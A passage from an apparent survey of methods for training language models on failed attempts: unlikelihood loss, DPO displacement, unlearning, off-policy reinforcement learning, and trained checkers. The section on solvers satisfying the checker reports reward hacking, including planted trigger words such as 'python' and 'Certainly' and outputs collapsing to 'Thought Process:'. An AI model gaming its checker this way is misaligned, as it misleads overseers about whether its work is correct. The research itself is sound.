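Penalties suppress an answer more slowly when they fall on the solver's fresh attempts, because the solver rarely produces an answer it has already learned to avoid. Each penalty lowers the answer's logit by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the solver gives that answer, so the average fall is p(1 − p) per attempt. When p is 0.1%, that is about 0.001, compared with 0.999 every time the answer comes up in a fixed dataset. Using fresh attempts isn't a complete safeguard, since one of Tang and colleagues' models wrote garbled text even when the penalties fell on its own recent attempts.

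### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, used a penalty that does have a floor. They wanted to stop language models repeating themselves. For an unwanted word with probability p, the *unlikelihood* loss is

−log(1 − p).

This reaches zero when p does. A step of size η lowers the word's logit by ηp, so the reduction shrinks as the word becomes less likely. In the example above, the same step on the third answer would leave the right answer at 8.9%.

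Welleck and colleagues always combined the penalty with imitation, so the model also had real text to move towards. They tried penalising words that had already appeared, unless they came next in the real text. They also let the model write 100 words and penalised those that belonged to a repeated sequence. The table shows how much the models repeated themselves when they always chose the most likely next word, and their *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts real text.

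| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| With penalties on earlier words | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| With penalties on the model's own repetitions | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| With both | 5.8% | 26.72 |

In human text, the share of repeated sequences was 0.6%. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with penalties on both earlier words and its own repetitions to the one trained only by imitation in 82% of comparisons. The penalties on earlier words slightly raised perplexity. They are crude because good writing often reuses words, and 49% of the words in the human text had already appeared among the previous 128. Penalties on the model's own repetitions were more precise and did not raise perplexity.

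A weakness of the unlikelihood loss is that it pushes hardest on words that are nearly certain. To avoid this, *RIFT* (Pei et al., 2026) replaces the logarithm with a penalty that is linear in p. A step then lowers the logit by ηp(1 − p), which is small for both rare and nearly certain words. Confident mistakes are therefore slow to correct, because at a probability of 99% a word's logit falls by only about a hundredth of the step size.

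### When the preferred answer loses probability

A method that names a better answer alongside each bad one might seem safe. DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from people's preferences, does this. Let d be the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer y⁺ since training began, minus the change for the rejected answer. The loss is

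−log σ(βd), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The loss can't go below zero, and the updates weaken as the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities widens. But the loss depends only on that gap. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer by 25 and that of the preferred answer by 5. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the preferred answer has become 148 times less probable.

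This happens often in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihood of both answers fell sharply, even on test prompts. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement* and study where the lost probability goes. In their simplest experiment, a model read a statement and said in one word whether it agreed. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

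Their explanation involves the vectors a model uses to represent words. A word's logit is the product of its vector and a vector that represents the text so far. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, the subtraction cancels what they have in common, which here includes their negative meaning.

Suppose the first number in each vector represents how negative a word is and the second how common it is, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (1, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 1), so a step in that direction raises the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 2. If "No" started at 85%, "Yes" at 10% and "Never" at 5%, the step changes these to about 75%, 24% and 2%. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, as intended, but it is also more likely to say "Yes".

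Displacement can be harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". The results were worse when they tried to train models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, a model wrote two responses, and a judge model marked each as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it counted as the preferred response. Otherwise, another model chose between them.

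DPO on these pairs reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both rates fell similarly on test requests. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training penalised one refusal to favour another. The models had generated the responses themselves before training began, but this did not prevent the drop in refusals.

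This seems to conflict with the finding that near misses are the most useful negative examples. The conflict is partly resolved because two refusals usually differ in wording but are equally acceptable, so a model learns little from such a pair, while a true near miss differs from the right answer in a way that matters. Near misses still risk displacement, though, because it depends on how similarly the model represents the two answers, whatever the reason for preferring one. Hamdan and Yuret avoided this risk by using their negative adapter only to rank answers.

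### Holding up the preferred answer

A common fix is to add an imitation term to the DPO loss, usually a multiple of −log π(y⁺). This term grows without limit as the preferred answer's probability falls toward zero, so it penalises large falls heavily. In the numerical example above, the DPO loss fell by 0.57 while the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 5. An imitation term with a weight of 0.2 would add 1.0 to the loss, so the same change would raise the total loss by 0.43. The developer has to choose the weight, and a large weight brings the training closer to plain imitation.

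Razin and colleagues compared the imitation term with removing the pairs most likely to cause displacement, which they identified by measuring how similarly the model represented the two answers internally. On general preference data, groups of pairs with higher similarity scores always caused a larger drop in the probability of the preferred answers. The number of textual differences between the answers did not usefully predict this drop. The imitation term prevented the fall in refusals, and training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity raised the refusal rate further. However, removing pairs wastes most of the data, because keeping much more than 15% of them brought the fall back.

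### Where the missing probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another cause, which doesn't require the two answers to be similar. They trained small language models with DPO on 5,000 pairs of answers written in advance by people or other models, and tracked many possible responses, including rephrased versions of both answers. All of these became less probable, while responses the model already favoured became more probable. The average log-probability of the response produced by choosing the most likely word at every step rose from −113 to −63.

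Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*, and the table at the start of this section shows it on a small scale. They prove that penalising one option always raises the probability of the most likely remaining option. The others usually lose probability, and lose more of it, when the penalised option was already unlikely and the solver's favourite is far ahead. The solver's favourite words don't necessarily form a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may explain why some models start repeating phrases after this kind of training.

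To fix this, they trained the model to imitate both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO. This made the rejected answers more probable, so the later penalties no longer fell on answers the model almost never gave. It also made the model temporarily worse. Before DPO, ChatGPT, acting as a judge, preferred this model's responses to the ordinary model's in only 47% of comparisons. After four rounds of DPO on both models, that rose to 69%, and Claude, a second judge, preferred them in 60%. After six rounds, the figures had fallen to 67% and 54%.

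*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read both images and text, finds that DPO's own damping often doesn't weaken the penalty enough to prevent squeezing when the rejected answer is an easy one. This damping weakens updates on pairs that the model already separates well. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and recommends an existing training method that avoids steep regions.

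Removing the penalty may not be the best solution either. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined the two halves of DPO separately. The penalty half at first worked against the changes that DPO eventually produced, but it later helped shape the model's behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The penalty may therefore be part of why DPO generalises better than imitation.

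### Penalties with nothing to prefer

Sometimes a developer has only negative examples. In *unlearning*, the aim is to make a trained model stop producing particular material, such as private information, and there may be no preferred answer to put in its place. Simply raising the loss on that material is a penalty without a floor, and it can ruin the whole model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses this by dropping the preferred answer from DPO. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, the loss is

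(2/β) log(1 + r^β).

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the method's stability to the lower bound this loss has for any finite β. The gradient also shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. It equals the gradient of an ordinary penalty on the log-probability multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. This factor starts at 1. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) sets β to 0.9, which reduces the factor to 3% once an answer has fallen to 1% of its original probability. With β at 0.1, the factor would still be 77%, and as β approaches zero, the method approaches the ordinary, unbounded penalty.

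As the push fades, it removes what remains more slowly. It also doesn't direct the removed probability anywhere in particular, so squeezing can still occur while the push is strong.

### Learning from old failures

Reinforcement learning often has to train models on old attempts. Generating and checking an attempt can take minutes or hours, and large training systems produce new attempts while the model is still learning from earlier ones. PPO and GRPO handle this by ignoring some updates once an attempt's probability has changed too much. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiments, PPO stopped lowering the probability of a failed attempt once that probability had fallen by 20%. This prevented a collapse, but the model soon had little left to learn from each batch.

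Le Roux and colleagues' own method tapers the penalties instead. It imitates successful attempts at full strength, however improbable they have become, and multiplies the penalty on each failed attempt by

min(1, π/μ),

where μ is the attempt's probability when the solver produced it and π is its probability now. Suppose the third answer in the opening example came from an older version of the solver that gave it a probability of 20%. Its weight would now be 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, and the penalty would lower the right answer only from 9% to 8.7%. They prove that their training objective is bounded as long as this weight can fall all the way to zero.

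The tapered method nearly doubled Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MATH. On GSM8K it did better than PPO and DPO, and much better than the same method trained on successes alone. It still improved the model in a harsher test, where 60% of the attempts were failures and the usual limit on the size of each update was much looser. In that test, a version that gave both successes and failures the untruncated weight π/μ made the model worse, raising the share of unusable solutions from 12% before training to 31% at the end.

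Tapering has a drawback with long texts. If every token in a 500-token failure becomes 1% less probable, π/μ for the whole text falls to 0.7%, and the failure has almost no further influence. The good steps in the failure also affect this ratio, so a change in how the solver words them can reduce the penalty on the actual mistake.

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) leaves the penalties untapered but makes them smaller. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0, and training uses the reward minus a baseline V. The solver learns only from successes when V is 0, as in filtering, and only from failures when V is 1. The choice of V makes no difference on average in on-policy training, but it changes what the solver finally learns when training uses old attempts.

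Suppose an old solver used correct method A 30% of the time, correct method B 20% of the time and a wrong method 50% of the time. The table uses their formula to calculate the end result of training on its attempts, assuming each method has its own logit.

| Baseline V | Method A | Method B | Wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
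| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Arnal and colleagues proved that the solver improves, or at least gets no worse, when the baseline V is below the old solver's average reward, which is 0.5 here. When V is at or above that average, the solver generally settles on a single answer, and when V is above it, that answer may be worse than the old solver's average. A very low baseline is safe but slow because, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows, lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding some imitation of everything the old solver wrote, including its mistakes.

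A later comparison gives this method mixed support. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) trained models on outdated attempts and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems. The lowered baseline averaged 48.4%, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher than GRPO on four sets, with a nine-point lead on MATH, but lower on the three drawn from the AMC and AIME competitions.

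The two 2025 papers seem to disagree about how much weight to give failures. Arnal and colleagues recommend learning mainly from successes when the attempts are old. Le Roux and colleagues got their best results when successes made up only 10% to 20% of the total weight. For example, if half the attempts succeed, a baseline of 0.8 turns scores of +1 and −1 into +0.2 and −1.8, which gives successes 10% of the weight. The taper probably explains the difference, because heavy penalties are dangerous if they stay at full strength after an answer has become rare, but much less so if they fade.

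Le Roux and colleagues also tried keeping just one success per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with failures. On GSM8K, accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they sampled attempts uniformly. This worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where successes were rare and the model needed all of them.

### Conditions for stable training

Stable training doesn't guarantee that a solver will keep the best behaviour once it finds it. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that, within a broad class of updates based on old attempts, an update must have one of two features to leave an optimal solver unchanged. It can weight every attempt by π/μ, but for long texts this weight is a product of many factors and varies wildly. Or it can combine the right baseline with a *KL penalty*, which grows as the solver moves away from a reference model.

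Suppose a reference model gives a right answer and a wrong answer 50% of the time each, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the KL penalty for an answer is log(π/0.5), where π is the solver's current probability of giving it. The average reward minus penalty is highest when the solver gives the right answer 73.1% of the time and the wrong one 26.9%. At that point, the reward minus the penalty is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 for the right answer and 0 + 0.62 = 0.62 for the wrong one. If the baseline is also 0.62, both scores are zero, so it no longer matters which old attempts the training data contains. But the solver is still wrong more than a quarter of the time. A smaller penalty would make it wrong less often but let it move further from the reference model.

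*Ring-Zero* (2026), on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, reports that removing the KL penalty made the output lose variety and the reward crash, while training with it remained stable. But Le Roux and colleagues trained without one, so a KL penalty isn't always necessary if the penalties on failures fade.

GRPO's scores add up to zero within each group, but the updates can still be unbalanced because the loss multiplies each score by the attempt's negative log-probability. If this averages 0.2 per token for a success and 2 for a failure, the failure contributes ten times as much to the loss, even when the two scores are equal and opposite. *ASymPO* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a cause of instability when training uses outdated attempts without a record of how probable they originally were.

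The right balance between successes and failures can also change during training. When Zeng and colleagues gave failures five times the weight of successes on medical questions, the model earned its highest reward but fluctuated strongly late in training. They therefore multiplied the weight of successes by the ratio of the model's current entropy to its initial entropy, within set limits. If the output becomes too random, successes count for more, which makes it less random.

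Some collapses have little to do with penalties on failures. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) trained models to reason more briefly by rewarding short correct answers and, in some runs, penalising long wrong ones. Larger penalties generally made the reasoning shrink faster, sometimes until accuracy collapsed. But accuracy also collapsed in one of the runs without any such penalty.

### Correct answers marked wrong

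All these repairs assume that the negative examples really are wrong, but a crude answer check may reject a correct "0.5" because the reference answer is written as "1/2".

Random marking errors do limited harm in on-policy training that uses both rewards and penalties. If correct answers are meant to earn +1 and wrong ones −1, but the check rejects a share f of correct answers and accepts a share g of wrong ones, then correct answers earn 1 − 2f on average and wrong ones −1 + 2g. The difference between them shrinks from 2 to 2(1 − f − g). With f at 20% and g at 5%, the difference is three quarters of its usual size, and the solver still learns in the right direction. Systematic errors are worse, because if the check always rejects the answers that a correct method produces, the solver learns to abandon that method.

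Marking errors also matter more as the solver improves. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers. When the solver is right half the time, about one penalty in 20 falls on a correct answer, but when it is right 95% of the time, almost half do. GRPO can magnify the effect of these errors. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct but the check rejects one, that attempt gets a score of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. With accurate marking, the problem would have had no effect on training.

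*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) studies training that penalises wrong answers by an amount λ, using factual questions that a program marks against reference answers. If the program rejects a correct answer, that answer loses its reward of 1 and also incurs the penalty, which lowers its score by 1 + λ. With λ at 3, wrongly rejecting answers in 2% of cases lowers the average score by 0.08. Because of this risk, the paper includes a hand audit of its marking. It labels a conclusion as sensitive to the marking if an error of the estimated size could reverse it.

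A correct step in a failed attempt is a more common kind of mislabelled negative. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching for information, and found that GRPO penalised a substantial share of steps that were probably correct. In the runs where the agents' language broke down, penalties had outweighed rewards almost throughout training. Well-formed sentences were penalised whenever they appeared in attempts with wrong answers, and too few attempts succeeded to offset those penalties. Per-step contrasts reduce this problem.

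How far to trust penalties depends on whether a check is more reliable when it accepts an answer or when it rejects one. Xu and colleagues' tests were reliable only when a program failed, so they suited training with penalties alone. If a check compares final answers and rejects correct ones written in an equivalent form, its acceptances are more reliable than its rejections. That is a reason to prefer filtering or to give the check's penalties less weight.

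## Training a separate checker on failures

A developer can also use failures without penalising the solver. The solver learns only from correct attempts, as in filtering, and a separate checker learns from both correct and wrong ones. The checker can pick one of the solver's attempts at a new problem, provide rewards for further training, or warn an agent before it acts. A checker that only picks or warns doesn't change the solver's weights, so it can't cause the collapses that penalties sometimes cause. The approach also fits the theorem that labelled errors make detection possible where correct examples alone do not.

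### From labelled attempts to a ranking

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, gave the procedure its standard form. They collected the 8,500 school-level problems of GSM8K and used 7,500 of them for training:

1. Fine-tune a solver on correct solutions, but for only two passes through the data, because its attempts become less varied after that.
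2. Sample 100 attempts at each training problem and label each attempt by its final answer.
3. Train a checker, which starts as a copy of the solver, to predict the label from the problem and the attempt.
4. Sample 100 attempts at each new problem and return the one with the highest score.

The second step produces about 750,000 labelled attempts. If s is the checker's score and z is the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), the loss is (s − z)². When 30% of similar attempts are correct, the average loss is lowest at s = 0.3, so the score estimates the probability that an attempt is correct. The loss also cannot fall below zero, unlike a plain penalty on a wrong answer. The last step needs no answer key, so the checker can score attempts at problems that nobody has solved.

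A solver with 6 billion parameters and a checker of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned solver with 175 billion. The smaller system made 100 attempts at each problem and the larger one made only one, so part of the advantage came from extra computation. The checker didn't help when there were few training problems, and Cobbe and colleagues think this is because it memorised the correct answers before it could learn what correct reasoning looks like.

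A large solver with a small checker did much better than a small solver with a large checker, which suggested to Cobbe and colleagues that even the successful checkers relied on fairly coarse cues. Accuracy rose with the number of attempts up to 400, then fell. To see why, suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is a wrong answer that the checker scores above every correct one. The chance of at least one such attempt is about 10% among 100 attempts, 33% among 400 and 96% among 3,200. With 3,200 attempts, the best method was to choose the most common answer among roughly the 30 highest-ranked attempts.

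Cobbe and colleagues collected all their wrong attempts from one fixed solver. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected theirs over three rounds of filtering, with 16 attempts per problem in each round. They trained the solver on only the correct attempts and the checker on both correct and wrong ones. Because the solver improved between rounds, the later wrong attempts were harder examples for the checker.

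V-STaR trained its checker with DPO on pairs of correct and wrong solutions. The checker scored each new attempt by the probability it assigned to that text. On mathematics and programming tests, Llama 2 models trained this way were 4 to 17 percentage points more accurate than models trained with earlier methods. The comparison with plain filtering is uneven, because V-STaR chose from 64 attempts while the filtered solver had only one. But V-STaR also beat a checker trained on the same number of attempts from a single round, and on GSM8K it beat a majority vote over the same number of attempts. Most of the benefit came from the first 16 attempts.

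Researchers still use this pipeline. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026), a checker trained on four attempts at each of 2,000 GSM8K questions helps decide when a model should rewrite part of its answer. The success rate rose to 78.8%, from 68.7% when the model chose its most probable output.

### What an accepted answer is worth

Suppose a solver is right 30% of the time and makes ten attempts at a problem. The checker accepts 90% of correct attempts (its *hit rate*, h) and 20% of wrong ones (its *false-acceptance rate*, f). On average, three attempts are correct and seven are wrong, so the checker accepts 2.7 correct attempts and 1.4 wrong ones. If p is the solver's success rate, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

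ph / (ph + (1 − p)f) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%.

The table repeats the calculation for easier and harder problems.

| Solver's success rate | Hit rate | False-acceptance rate | At least one of ten attempts is correct | An accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 20% | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 30% | 90% | 20% | 97% | 66% |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 40% | 19% |
| 5% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

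The checker is equally good in the first three rows, but its acceptances become less reliable on hard problems because there are more wrong attempts for it to accept. On the hardest problems, all ten attempts are usually wrong, and, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out, no checker can recover a good solution that the solver didn't produce. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) ran into this limit with a critic that picks promising ideas for machine learning programs, so it also used the critic's predictions as rewards to train the solver to propose better ideas.

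Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define *verifier gain* as the chance that an accepted answer is correct minus the solver's success rate. In the table, the gain is 21 points on the easy problem, 36 on the medium one and 14 or 7 on the hard one. They tested 144 solver-checker pairs, sampling until the checker accepted an answer or the solver had made ten attempts. They found that verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

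The last row of the table is the most realistic for hard problems, because hit rates also fall as problems get harder. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without a reference answer. The models recognised correct answers less often on harder problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they were judging. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the checker's own solution.

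The rate of false acceptances depended mainly on the solver. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by h/f, the hit rate divided by the false acceptance rate. Even if the checker accepted every correct answer, that factor would be about 3.1 for the weaker solver and 1.2 for the stronger one, so accepting the stronger solver's answer provides very little evidence that it is correct. Zhou and colleagues found that weak solvers often contradict themselves, while strong ones tend to build a consistent argument on an early mistake, so wrong answers from strong solvers are more likely to be near misses.

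A better checker didn't solve this problem. As a checker, GPT-4o improved the results of strong solvers little more than Qwen2.5-7B did. But Zhou and colleagues only prompted these models to judge, and training them on labelled failures might have raised their rejection rates.

### Checkers that write critiques

Cobbe and colleagues' checker outputs only a score. Many recent checkers write a critique first because labels of "correct" and "wrong" alone don't teach a model why a solution is wrong, as *Critique to Verify* (2025) argues. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a checker to write a short critique of a computer program and then a verdict. It uses the probability of the verdict "pass" as the score. These scores matched actual pass rates better than scores predicted directly. When a coding model has written several programs, the system runs only the highest-ranked ones, and if they all fail,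 it returns the critiques to the model.

Shao and colleagues trained their proof checker to list the problems in a proof and then give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was the checker's score and s was a mathematician's. The checker could therefore earn the full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly while listing errors it had invented. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second checker to judge whether the listed problems were real, and multiplied the first checker's reward by the second checker's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 and the scores were no less accurate, although the ratings came from the same kind of model that had supplied the reward.

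They then used the checker to train a solver that writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward and the assessment's quality makes up 24%. A worthless proof earns nothing if the solver declares it complete, but up to 0.24 if the solver correctly identifies its faults. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Using a lot of computation for searching and checking, the trained model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

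*Critique-RL* (2025) compares training a solver directly with leaving it fixed and training a separate critic, whose critiques the solver uses to revise its answers. In the experiment, a single revised answer was more accurate than a majority vote over 12 answers from a solver trained directly by reinforcement learning.

### Checkers that score each step

A checker can also score every step of a solution, which helps when the final answer is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the main difficulty is getting reliable labels without people marking every step. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, labels each step with its value, estimated by resampling as Setlur and colleagues did. PRIME, a later method, needs no separate step labels because it derives step scores from labels on final answers.

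Step scores are most useful as rewards when every attempt at a problem fails and the answer check provides no signal. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a step checker only in that case and otherwise relies on the answer check, which it treats as more trustworthy.

Adding up step scores rewards a solver for padding its solutions. If two sound steps score 0.9 each and a wrong one scores 0.1, the total is 1.9. Ten more trivial steps at 0.9 each would raise the total to 10.9 but leave the lowest score at 0.1. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a method called PURE that uses the minimum instead of the sum to make such exploitation harder.

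### Warning an agent before it acts

Choosing among finished attempts does little good if the agent has already deleted a file or submitted a form. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, trained a model that intervenes before the agent acts. At each step, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposes an action. The trained model, based on Qwen3.5-27B, either lets the action pass or describes the failure it predicts and how to avoid it. The agent then decides again. The agent's weights never change, so the method works for models available only through a paid service.

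To make the training data, Wang and colleagues ran the agent three times on each training task. A language model compared successful and failed runs of the same task, found the step where the failed run went wrong, and wrote a warning for that step. All other steps received the label "pass". The warning model first learned to imitate these labels, then trained alongside the agent, with the agent's success or failure as its reward.

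The table shows success rates in per cent on ScienceWorld, a set of science tasks in a text-based world, and WebArena-Lite, where agents use realistic websites.

| Help given to the agent | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 72.7 |
| A successful run of a similar task | 70.2 | 73.3 |
| Warnings, after imitation only | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| Warnings, after practice with the agent | 78.9 | 80.4 |

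A single successful example brought most of the improvement that the imitation-trained warnings did on ScienceWorld. The failures became clearly more useful only after the warning model had learned, through reinforcement learning, which warnings helped. Part of that gain comes from reinforcement learning in general, since it also improved other kinds of advice on ScienceWorld, though the warnings remained the best.

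Wang and colleagues chose warnings after studying advice of all kinds. Of the advice that changed the agent's decision, 76.8% predicted a failure, compared with 29.0% of the advice that left the decision unchanged. The model also needed balanced training labels. When trained on the original data, in which "pass" was far more common, it issued warnings at only 3.2% of steps on ScienceWorld, and the agent succeeded 67.2% of the time. When trained on equal numbers of warnings and passes, it issued warnings at 26.4% of steps, and the agent's success rate rose to 72.3%.

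In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a classifier flags which of a coding agent's proposed actions are uncertain or risky enough to need scoring, and another model scores them.

### Checking a different solver

A checker trained on one solver's failures may miss another solver's errors. V-STaR did better than a checker trained on a single round of attempts, which suggests that the source of the failures matters. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that moving to a stronger solver is especially risky.

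Some checkers, however, transfer well to other models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained detectors to find invented names and other false details in a model's text. The chance that a detector ranked a random error above a random correct item typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when the text came from another model. *PromptPort* (2026) trained a checker for information extraction on the output of four models and tested it on six. Its accuracy score was 0.874 or 0.884, depending on which four were used, compared with 0.890 after training on all six. That test understates the loss, because most of the test output came from models used in the checker's training. Both tasks also involve short factual items, on which different models probably make similar mistakes. Warnings from Wang and colleagues' model improved all four other agents they tried,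 but only in the environment they had trained the model for.

A checker can also be too similar to the solver. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families, because they tend to accept reasoning that resembles their own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had more mixed results. A reviewer from another model family caught 58% of factual errors, compared with 48% for a review without a second model. On code, it caught slightly more errors (40.0% against 36.7%), but a smaller share of its objections were right (35.6% against 46.9%). A sensible compromise may be to train the checker on the current solver's failures but build it from a different model.

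### Solvers that learn to satisfy the checker

A checker that picks among a solver's attempts can wrongly accept only what the solver already writes. When the checker's score becomes the solver's reward, training makes whatever the checker accepts more probable, including wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of mistake a checker makes matters more than how often it occurs. A mistake that the solver can reliably trigger may ruin the solver, even if the mistake is rare at first.

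Egashira and colleagues built such faults into an answer check for arithmetic tasks. With an accurate check, the solver reached 85.6% accuracy. When the check also accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it earned too little reward compared with ordinary attempts.

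Trained checkers and language model judges have similar faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which 94% of a solver's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that solvers trained against step checkers could earn nearly perfect rewards while almost none of their answers were right. Writing a critique does not by itself protect a checker from being fooled. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which simple patterns fooled critique-writing checkers in up to 77.9% of cases, while checkers that only output a score held up well.

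One remedy is to keep training the checker on the solver's latest attempts. *ExecuCritic* does this by training both models on the same programs, with labels from running the code. Proofs have no such test, so Shao and colleagues had their checker examine each new proof many times and used the second checker to confirm any faults it reported. A proof with confirmed faults received the lowest confirmed score, and one with no confirmed faults counted as correct. They sent unclear cases to experts or left them out. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human marking. The labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but a proof would still enter the data as correct if both checkers consistently missed its fault.

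### Whether learning to judge improves solving

A checker that has learned from failures might also be a better solver. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. Both copies had 1,000 steps of GRPO training. The judging data contained equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, at solving problems from six tests and at judging another model's solutions.

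| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to judge improved solving about as much as training to solve did. It also made solutions shorter, and the largest model used about a quarter as many tokens. Training to solve barely improved judging in the two smaller models, but the largest gained 4.4 points at judging from training to solve and 5.0 from training to judge. Chen and colleagues conclude that training to solve doesn't do the same for judging, but the difference may shrink as models get larger. Alternating between the two gave the largest model its best solving result,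 40.3%.

Both kinds of training may have improved solving only modestly. With a majority vote over 32 attempts at each MATH problem, the smallest model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to judge. Learning to judge may also involve a good deal of practice at solving because, as Zhou and colleagues observed, a model without a reference answer often has to work out the solution itself.

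V-STaR's checker became much better at ranking solutions during its first 2,000 training updates, but worse at solving problems itself. The form of training probably explains why this result differed from that of Chen and colleagues' models. V-STaR's checker was trained with DPO, which changed the probabilities of the solutions themselves and can make even the preferred ones less probable. Chen and colleagues' models learned to write a judgement about a solution that was already in the prompt.

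## Putting failed attempts into the training text

Developers can train the solver itself on failures, by next-token prediction with no penalty, instead of using them only to train a separate checker. If the failures are the solver's own, this should make it worse. Suppose again that a solver chooses equally often between method A, which succeeds 90% of the time, and method B, which succeeds 10% of the time. In 1,000 attempts it fails 500 times, and 450 of those failures use B. If it learns to imitate its failures exactly, it will use B 90% of the time, and its success rate will drop from 50% to 18%.

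But in most of these experiments, the failed attempts come from another model, usually a stronger one, and may be better than the solver's usual work. The training text can also include information about the failure, such as a label, a correction or a goal that the attempt did achieve.

### Failures without a label

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B write solutions to mathematics problems and to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They sorted the solutions into correct and wrong by their final answers. Then they trained five models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on the correct solutions, an equal number of wrong ones, or both sets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. "Other reasoning" covers a planning test and a medical exam.

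| Training solutions | Mathematics | General reasoning | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
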